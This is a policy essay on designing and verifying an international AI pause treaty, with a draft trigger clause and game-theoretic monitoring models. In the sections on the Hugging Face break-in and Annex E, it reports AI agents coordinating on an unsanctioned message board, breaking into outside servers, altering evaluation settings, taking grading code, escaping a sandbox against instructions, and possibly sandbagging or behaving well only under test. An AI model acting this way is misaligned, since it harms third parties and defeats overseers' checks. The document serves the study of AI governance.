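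The AI measures closest to the danger are mostly the hardest for outsiders to check. Satellites can find a large data centre, but outsiders can estimate how much AI speeds up a company's research only if the company lets them in. The cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial exception because it measured a dangerous ability directly and is easy to repeat, though the testers still needed access to the model.

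### Precision without a judge

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions that can vary independently. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties give third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Abbott and colleagues rate both the Montreal Protocol and the US–Soviet arms treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation.

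That rating fits the column on who decides, and it helps explain why a few imprecise words did so much damage in otherwise precise treaties. Abbott and colleagues observe that when no court or agency has authority over an imprecise rule, the states it governs usually interpret it themselves.

An imprecise rule can work well when a court or agency has strong authority to interpret it. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community banned specific business agreements, such as price fixing, and any others that distorted competition. The European courts and the Commission gradually turned the general ban into detailed law. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, AI safety institutes would have to judge "unacceptable" risks without a similar body of past decisions to guide them.

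A withdrawal clause could also weaken an obligation to pause. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban treaty that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that feared losing an AI race could plausibly claim this, especially when the trigger condition had just been met.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A legislature settles the content of a rule in advance, as in "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, as in "Do not drive recklessly". The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing if the same question will come up often. If a rule takes ten extra months to negotiate and saves two months of argument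 at each use, the time saved equals the extra negotiating time at the fifth use.

Plutonium accounting recurs regularly, which favours a rule. A pause might begin only once, which by this calculation favours a standard. But the calculation gives equal weight to a month of argument before the treaty and a month after a laboratory has passed the limit, when delay could be far more dangerous. It also assumes that somebody has the authority to apply the standard.

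### Honest breaches and deliberate ones

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally mean to keep their treaties, and that when they fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of means, and the time that economic and social changes take. They recommended information, help and dispute settlement rather than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high mainly because most treaties demand little beyond what governments would have done anyway. A treaty that demands more makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement.

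Russia's CFC factories support the first view, since money did more than threats to close them. Krasnoyarsk supports the second, since a Soviet official had noted privately that the radar contradicted the treaty, so ambiguity was the government's excuse and not the cause of the breach. The Threshold Test Ban could support either view. The supposed large violations disappeared as measurements improved, but the limit was also high enough to let both countries carry on testing, so they gave up little by complying.

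A pause would mean giving up a great deal, so the warning from Downs and his colleagues is the more relevant one. But honest uncertainty will remain. Anthropic and METR could not settle how much AI had accelerated the company's research, even when both had the evidence.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, instead blames the accuser, arguing that the United States is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The Threshold Test Ban is poor evidence for this, since the United States accused the Soviet Union for years based on estimates that were later lowered. The IAEA's Board is a better example of such reluctance, because it put off its report on Iran five times.

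### Monitoring that reveals too much

If both sides would gain from an agreement and inspectors could verify it, it is puzzling that governments so rarely reach one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps to the deal if:

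[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for complying, which a cheat loses when the other side finds out. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success, the monitors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If faster breakout doubles the chance of success to 20%, they need at least an 88% chance.

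The monitored state can also safely allow only so much openness. Inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a conflict, and if they learn enough, that government will prefer to abandon the deal and use the information. No agreement is possible when one side needs more openness for reassurance than the other can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Britain had resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were.

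Battleship tonnage was hard to verify even though spies could watch the shipyards. The British Admiralty was too confident when it wrote in 1932 that observers would readily detect a large excess in tonnage. Most of the attachés who suspected that Japan's *Yamato* was oversized still underestimated it by about 18,000 tons.

In an AI laboratory, the files that inspectors would need as evidence often also contain the developer's secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. This would make a forbidden training run very hard to hide, but it would also show a rival's inspectors how to train a better model. Anthropic redacted evidence for this reason even when it had invited the evaluator itself.

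Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks AI may make the conflict worse. Better analysis helps a government detect cheating, but it also lets that government infer more secrets from whatever its rival discloses. He recalls the test ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

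The INF negotiators gave up "anytime, anywhere" inspections. At a missile factory, they installed a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Cryptography might allow similar checks on AI. An article in Lawfare describes methods by which one government could run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another government without revealing anything else. The proof would cover only declared data, so it would not reveal a cluster of chips that the government had left off its list. Another option is a neutral monitor who reports only whether a state complies, but both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for spying.

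### The case for some vagueness

Treaty drafters are often vague on purpose. Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasise in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer agreements with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation. Two governments that could not agree on a numerical threshold might both sign a clause about "unacceptable risk".

An exact limit can also be too lenient. Abbott and colleagues imagine a road where people normally drive at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Parties also have an incentive to stop just short of an exact limit, as Russia claimed to have done with the 9M729.

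North Korea is the best evidence for this defence. The Board could act on its inspectors' inability to verify, which is a matter of judgement. A clause that required 8 kilograms to be missing would have failed to trigger. The same flexibility allowed the Board to be lenient towards South Korea and Egypt, which made its decisions somewhat less consistent.

But the Board could vote over the objections of the accused. Under the ABM and INF treaties, every decision needed the consent of the accused, and imprecise wording about purpose let it argue its case for years. So the cases in the table support vague wording only where someone other than the accused has the power to interpret it, and no body has that power over the AI measures yet.

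A party that stops short of a well-placed limit has done what the treaty requires, which weakens the complaint about stopping short. The practice becomes a problem when the remaining gap is smaller than the measurement error, as with a research speed-up of 1.9 against a limit of 2, and vaguer wording would not make the measurement more accurate.

### Where the analogies break

International lawyers and arms control specialists disagree about which precedents apply to AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent legal work to regulate the technology. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether international law should govern AI at all. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, uses the IAEA as the precedent for a new institution. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the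 Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticise AI researchers for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. In the first, IAEA inspectors look inside a state to confirm that its civilian programme really is civilian. In the second, states check each other's compliance with limits negotiated in arms control treaties. A pause would need both, because a government would have to supervise its own companies and then convince a rival that it had done so.

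Treaties have covered privately made products before. Companies made CFCs, and governments could count their output without understanding much chemistry. AI companies often understand what a measurement means better than their governments do, and so far they have mostly set their own thresholds and judged whether they have reached them.

The analogy fails more completely for software. The Soviet Union could demolish a radar and Iran could ship heavy water abroad, and other governments could confirm that these were gone. A trained model is a set of files, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted its last copy. A thief who copies a model also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The chips needed to run the copy are still physical objects, which is one reason so many proposals focus on them.

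The AI proxies also go out of date much faster. The IAEA has kept roughly the same figure for a bomb's worth of plutonium since the 1970s, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold a year. If a compute limit were reviewed every four years, as under the Montreal Protocol, it could become 6⁴ = 1,296 times too loose between reviews. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for an annual review and another for a revision every couple of months, but the parties could disagree at each revision.

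There is also no agreed way to convert a measurement into a harm. The ozone treaty lists ozone-depleting potentials, but no similar list exists for a FLOP or a point of loss. Experts also disagree about which test results are informative. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. Testers who worry that they elicited the ability poorly, or that the model underperformed deliberately, would trust the failure less.

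When CFCs were phased out, producers could sell other chemicals, and refrigerators went on working. A pause in AI development would leave existing models in use but offer no substitute for the next one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma that governments face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is also useful for repairing them, so limiting its general capability restricts both uses.

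The largest difference may be strategic. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because the first country to gain a large lead might keep it permanently. He therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each side warns the other of large training runs but neither stops. Martin and Kelly are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development.

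If this account of the incentives is right, a trigger clause mainly has to reassure two governments that already want to stop. If one government expects a lasting monopoly, even perfect monitoring would only show its rival that it had continued AI development.

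## A draft trigger clause, tested against past failures

The clause below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its figures are there only to make the arithmetic concrete. It assumes that the United States, China and other states have signed a treaty, registered their AI chips and set up a technical panel with resident inspectors.

> **Article X: Pause (illustration only)**
>
> 1. The Panel opens a review when a developer in any party's territory (a) trains a model whose pretraining loss reaches the alarm level in Annex A; (b) uses more compute on a model than the alarm level in Annex B; (c) has a model that passes a test in Annex C within the budget stated there; or (d) runs an AI system that enters a computer, or runs commands on one, without written permission covering that computer. A training run that reaches an alarm level stops until the review ends.
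> 2. The annexes fix the test texts, counting rules and tolerances. Before this article takes effect on [date], the parties jointly measure the same models. If they have not agreed on a figure by then, the Panel's figure applies. Any later correction applies only to reviews that open after it.
> 3. Within 15 days, the party concerned gives the Panel the information and access it requests. The Panel finds against the party on any question it leaves unanswered.
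> 4. Within 30 more days, the Panel decides by majority whether the event in paragraph 1 occurred, whatever its purpose.
> 5. If the Panel decides that it did, all parties halt the activities in Annex D 15 days after the decision, unless two thirds of them, including the United States and China, vote against a pause. If fewer than 100 agents took part in an event under 1(d), only the developer concerned pauses. A party that is withdrawing, or that the Panel has found in breach, loses its vote, and the others decide without it.
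> 6. Every January the figures in Annex B fall to a sixth of their previous value, unless the parties vote otherwise.
> 7. A pause ends when the Panel finds that the conditions in Annex E are met, or after 12 months unless the United States and China both extend it. If inspectors report a breach of the pause, the Panel decides within 10 days whether the other parties may resume.

Paragraph 1 uses four measures because each has a known gap. For instance, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining, and a compute limit doesn't account for gains in efficiency. Using more measures also causes more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%. A single measure therefore triggers only a review.

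The list leaves out the speed-up of AI research, although that comes closest to what Amodei fears. METR's estimate of the speed-up for Anthropic was so uncertain that a panel could argue over such a figure until the question no longer mattered.

Paragraph 3's duty to answer depends on inspectors who can ask good questions. AI Frontiers points to nuclear plants and banks, where inspectors already question employees and look at the premises. A party that has a good reason for being unable to give access, as Iran said it had after its nuclear sites were bombed, could use the 15 days to offer the Panel another way to check.

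The Panel might have seven scientists. The United States and China would each name two, and those four would choose the other three from a list the parties agreed on at signing, or draw lots if they could not agree. Scholefield and colleagues want safety institutes to supervise audits, and the same institutes could run the tests. The Panel would decide only what happened, not whether a pause was wise.

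Under paragraph 5, a pause continues unless a vote ends it, just as sanctions on Iran returned under snapback unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Either Washington or Beijing can therefore keep a pause in place by refusing to vote to end it. France gave up little by restoring sanctions on Iran, but a government that prolongs this pause also stops its own laboratories, which should discourage governments from doing so frivolously.

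The scheduled cut in paragraph 6 deals with "governance misspecification", in which a proxy written into a rule stops working as technology changes and the rule becomes useless or harmful. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, uses this term and counts compute thresholds among the proxies worth examining for the problem.

### Setting the alarm level

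The first issue is measurement error. Suppose the compute limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the inspectors' estimates have a standard error of 10%, or 10²⁴ FLOP. If they set the alarm level 1.645 standard errors below the limit, at 8.4 × 10²⁴, they will catch 95% of the runs that used 10²⁵. But a run that used 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is within the limit, will set off the alarm half the time.

Loss falls as models improve, so its alarm level has to be higher than its limit. The gap between them has to allow for measurement error and delay. For example, the limit might be 0.70, and a test of a million tokens might have a standard error of 0.0015. The three periods in paragraphs 3 to 5 add up to 60 days, and at OpenAI's recent rate of 0.156 a year, loss falls by about 0.026 in that time.

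| Allowance | Calculation | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Limit | 0.700 |
| Measurement error | 1.645 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.0025 | 0.7025 |
| A 60-day decision | 0.156 × 60 / 365 ≈ 0.0256 | 0.728 |

The allowance for error has a small drawback. With the alarm at 0.7025, a model whose true loss is 0.705 would trigger it only 5% of the time, and the full range of losses where false alarms are common spans about 12 days of progress. The allowance for delay has a much larger drawback, because a developer that levelled off at a loss of 0.71 would almost certainly trigger a review without ever passing the limit.

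The right allowance also depends on a rate that nobody can forecast. At 0.156 a year, a developer gets from 0.728 to 0.70 in about 66 days. At 0.022 a year, the rate that held until February 2026, the same distance would take more than 15 months, and the pause would begin over a year too early. It would be worse to assume the slow rate and get the fast one. The drafters would have set the alarm at about 0.706, and the pause would have begun about 46 days after a developer passed the limit.

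Loss also falls in jumps from one model to the next. A company whose last model scored 0.75 might finish its next one at 0.69, with no model in between. Inspectors therefore have to test the copies that developers save during training, and a developer has to stop the run as soon as one of its copies reaches the alarm level. The 60-day allowance accounts for rivals who may be close behind that developer.

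### The Hugging Face break-in

Paragraph 1(d) is triggered by something an AI system has already done rather than by a prediction of danger. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a natural test for it. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored.

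Existing law might not have required a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes another incident that would escape the European Union's reporting duty because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as "serious incidents". That wording clearly covers a thief breaking into a developer's servers, but it fits less well when the model itself breaks into someone else's. A regulator could still argue that such a breach is "related to the model".

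| What the clause might require | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Physical damage | Probably missed |
| A serious breach "related to the model" | Arguable |
| An agent that acts against its developer's intentions | Caught, after a dispute about intentions |
| Entry into another organisation's computers | Caught |
| Entry into any computer without written permission | Caught |

The last two definitions give different results for an incident that OpenAI dates to 19 July. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A rule covering only other organisations' computers would have missed this, and no outside victim could have reported it.

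The limit of 100 agents is easy to choose with hindsight. If the drafters had chosen 1,000, the result would have depended on whether they counted the 700 agents that attacked or the 1,200 that used the message board. The clause needs some limit because agents also misbehave on a small scale. One OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then, against its instructions, posted a public pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The clause would have required a pause by OpenAI at most.

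OpenAI, which ran the agents, and Hugging Face, which owned the servers, both had direct evidence of the July break-in. No treaty required either company to tell a foreign government. Outsiders got an independent account in August. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The clause would have been faster. If the review had opened on 31 July, OpenAI would have had until 15 August to answer and the Panel until 14 September to decide, which is realistic given that METR had published its findings by then. The pause would have begun on 29 September unless the parties voted against it.

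Both governments might well have voted against the pause. Xi was in Washington during the voting period, and Trump said during the visit that both countries wanted to leave AI as it is. If both had voted against it and enough other parties had joined them, there would have been no general pause. If China had abstained, the pause would have begun on the day Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed their voluntary accord. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which a verified slowdown starts after a warning shot. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but it led only to a dialogue and a hotline between the two governments.

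An incident trigger also discourages developers from reporting their own agents, because a report may halt the whole industry. Hugging Face had no such reason to keep quiet, and a treaty should let victims and employees report directly to the Panel. For incidents inside a company, the inspectors would need the access logs.

### Breakout time

A proposal published shortly before the September summit derives its limits from breakout time, as the Iran deal did. It would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The margin is wide because AI progress accelerates and is hard to predict. If the estimate is three years and the true figure is one, governments still have time to act, but a similar error in a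 one-year estimate could leave them only four months.

The authority in charge could raise or lower the limit. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could lower the limit and order the newest models destroyed. It could also trade capability against hardware, since a strong model with few chips might leave the same breakout time as a weaker one with twice as many.

This is the right quantity to care about, but no one can calculate it as the negotiators did for Iran. They knew how much work enrichment takes and how much a centrifuge can do. For AI, neither the distance nor the speed is known. Suppose that danger begins at a loss of 0.70 and the parties want two years' warning. At the recent rate, the permitted loss would be:

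0.70 + 2 × 0.156 ≈ 1.01

That would rule out even GPT-3.5, at 0.99. At the earlier rate the answer is 0.744, which would permit the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, at 0.76. A secret project with few chips would probably advance more slowly than OpenAI has this year, but nobody knows by how much.

The proposal also estimates that full self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace. By that estimate, the world is already inside the margin, and under the proposal governments should destroy the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. No inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Breakout time is therefore more useful for setting how many chips a party may hold during a pause than for triggering one.

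### Why response time shrinks during a pause

Breakout time also changes after a pause has begun. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Each month diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap, so it helps less and less as the follower gets closer. If only the leader stops, and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed:

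catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the right-hand side is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9 ≈ 2, and a six-month lead lasts twelve months.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop and the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that both keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, and because quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but more chips to close it with, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

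The second half of the model asks whether monitoring can deter this. Each government gives a value of 3.2 to a secret advance that its rival fails to answer, 2.5 to a mutual pause, 1.0 to a race and 0.6 to waiting while the rival advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the result is a race. The pause is at least as attractive as cheating if:

2.5 ≥ (chance of capture × 1.0) + (chance of escape × 3.2)

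This requires a 32% chance of capture. The less time the inspectors have, the more intensively they must search to reach it. If m is the rate at which they would discover a secret advance, in discoveries per month, then m must be at least 0.383 divided by the catch-up time. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So m cannot exceed 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056, and the shortest catch-up time the agreement can survive is:

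0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
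| The response takes one month | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Paragraphs 3 to 5 of the sample clause take two months. According to the rows on response time, a government that had to wait that long before responding to a secret advance could rely on the pause for less than 11 months. Paragraph 7 therefore gives the Panel only 10 days to decide on a reported breach.

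The figure of 18.9 months is not a sound basis for planning a treaty, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. With a 32% chance of capture, a cheat would also succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of capture to 90% would require m to be at least 0.19 from the first day, more than three times what either country would pay. The cost of monitoring also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main obstacle to arms control.

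The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive in itself. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. If only reaching that milestone first matters, cheating did not give the follower a decisive advantage.

The model's results also depend on its risk figures. Its scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if one country develops AI at full speed. With risks that high, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little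 that it holds for only 0.1 months.

The model's dates are less robust than its finding that the time to respond to a cheat gets shorter as long as research capacity grows while AI models stay the same. This happens even though neither side can see any change in the gap. In the model, a treaty that also stopped research capacity from growing would keep that time from getting shorter, which is a good reason to list installing new AI chips among the activities in Annex D. Secret improvements in training methods would still shorten it.

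### Ending the pause

Critics of MIRI's draft treaty complain that it has no exit plan. Its defenders reply that the treaty's governing body can decide when to end the pause once developers produce credible safety cases, and that anything more specific today would be guesswork. That is a fair point about the science, but leaving the end of the pause to judgement gives a government that favours the pause reason to find the evidence insufficient. A government that expects to lose from the pause will foresee this and be less willing to join.

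Annex E could set two conditions. The developer must have repaired the fault behind any incident, as the Panel confirms by repeating the test. And a monitoring system must catch forbidden actions that the Panel's testers plant among an AI system's ordinary work. If the monitor catches all of 299 planted actions, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 actions of that kind, because:

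0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

This is the kind of concrete milestone Pachocki asked for. It covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, and a capable model might behave well whenever it recognises a planted test.

After 12 months, the default that started the pause reverses, and the pause ends unless the parties agree to extend it. A government will more readily accept a pause it cannot block if it knows the other side cannot prolong it alone. The weakness is that a party that dislikes the conditions can ignore them and wait for the pause to expire. A year also fits within Gan's 18.9 months, or 14.8 if the response takes a month, though those dates may be unreliable.

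In the simulation, how much a longer pause improves safety depends on an assumption about what happens after one country finishes the race. If both countries race at full speed, catastrophe follows 80% of the time. A 24-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers that to 7% if the first country to finish can remove the danger for everyone, but only to 79% if the other country also carries on to the finish.

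### Four old failures

Under paragraph 2, the parties measure the same models before any limit applies, a step the American and Soviet governments failed to take for nuclear tests. A correction cannot change the outcome of a review already open. Joint measurement could begin before anyone agrees to a pause. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could help the United States and China cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks. A government could still drag out the joint work. The Panel's figure would then apply by default, but a government that never accepted the figure will dispute the first finding based on it.

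The Soviet Union defended its Krasnoyarsk radar by saying that the radar's purpose was legal. Paragraph 4 rules out that defence, because a loss of 0.72 counts whether the model is for medicine or for war. Purpose would still matter in Annex D, which would have to exempt some safety research from the pause and so has the same labelling problem as a cap on research compute.

A government that wants to protect its sources, as the United States did over the 9M729 missile, could give its intelligence privately to the Panel, which would then investigate for itself. To hide which site the tip concerned, the Panel could ask to visit ten sites, nine of them chosen at random. The host would have 15 days to comply or have the disputed point decided against it. This works for a data centre, which is hard to move in two weeks, but less well for a few hundred chips in a container. An intelligence agency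 might also refuse to share what it knows with a panel that includes a rival's scientists.

The American attempt at snapback in 2020 failed because other governments disputed that the United States had standing to invoke it. Standing matters less under this clause, because a measurement or an incident opens the review without any government having to invoke it, and paragraph 5 states when a party loses its vote. Such rules would not have stopped Russia and China from rejecting the European notification in 2025, because a government that rejects a procedure as invalid can also deny the authority of the panel that runs it.

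### Wagman's indicators and Martin and Kelly's audits

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 start from the rivalry between the United States and China. The first is *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* by Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She thinks the two countries will not agree on values or on a general speed limit, but that neither gains from losing control of AI. She therefore proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and slow or pause specified work before a model reaches the dangerous capability. These warning signs would work like an alarm level, but the proposal gives no numerical thresholds.

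| Wagman's warning sign | Nearest measure in the sample clause | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in AI's autonomous share of AI research | None | A research task, and what counts as autonomous |
| More sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations | 1(d), if a system enters another computer | Manipulation inside the test |
| Sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | 1(c) | "Sharp" |
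| Unusual increases in compute use | 1(b), for a single model | "Unusual" |
| Practices that reduce what people can see of AI's work | None | A measure of visibility |

Her list covers the dangers better than the clause does, but it is worse at settling disputes. The brake would apply when AI approaches a dangerous capability "faster than safeguards can keep up", so the parties would have to compare two speeds that have no common unit. She does not expect perfect verification. Cheating only has to be detectable and bad enough for the cheater that complying is the better choice, which is also the condition in Gan's game.

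Martin and Kelly are more confident than Wagman that restraint is rational for both countries. She thinks it is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. The game supports her caution. Both countries in it prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Even with good monitoring, a race is still possible. So the case for restraint depends on the independent audits that Martin and Kelly consider possible. Those audits would supply the data for a trigger, but the parties would still have to choose the figure at which a constraint becomes a pause.

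### Where the clause still fails

Three of the four measures (the loss test, the compute count and the capability test) work only on models that the inspectors know about. A hidden cluster would escape all three, so having several measures gives little protection against the most determined cheats. Only the incident trigger might detect the cluster, and only after harm has occurred.

The rule on silence is also much harsher than its 1938 precedent, when Britain and the United States only released themselves from a limit. Under paragraph 3, one government's silence would stop its own laboratories and everyone else's. That government might prefer to leave the treaty, and 60 days gives it time to do so. A long notice period for withdrawal would help, at least legally, since the pause would still bind the government while it waited to leave.

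States outside the treaty leave another gap. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would oblige parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere. The annotations contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's weaker duty not to help others get nuclear weapons, and cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology early. The duty would close the gap only by committing parties to act against states that never agreed to the limit, and the parties would then need to agree on what is "reasonable".

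A false alarm could also do lasting harm. If the first pause stopped the industry for months over a faulty reading, the parties might vote down the next one, however good the evidence. Harsher penalties for cheating would not help, because they also make governments less willing to join. Better detection and fewer false alarms avoid that problem, so spending money on the instruments is more useful than writing harsher penalties into the text.

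Paragraph 5 is the part least likely to survive a negotiation, because it lets China and the United States each keep the other's laboratories idle for up to a year. Without it, the first four paragraphs would still oblige governments to answer questions and would produce an agreed account of the facts within 45 days. After the July break-in, both governments would have had that account before Xi arrived in Washington.
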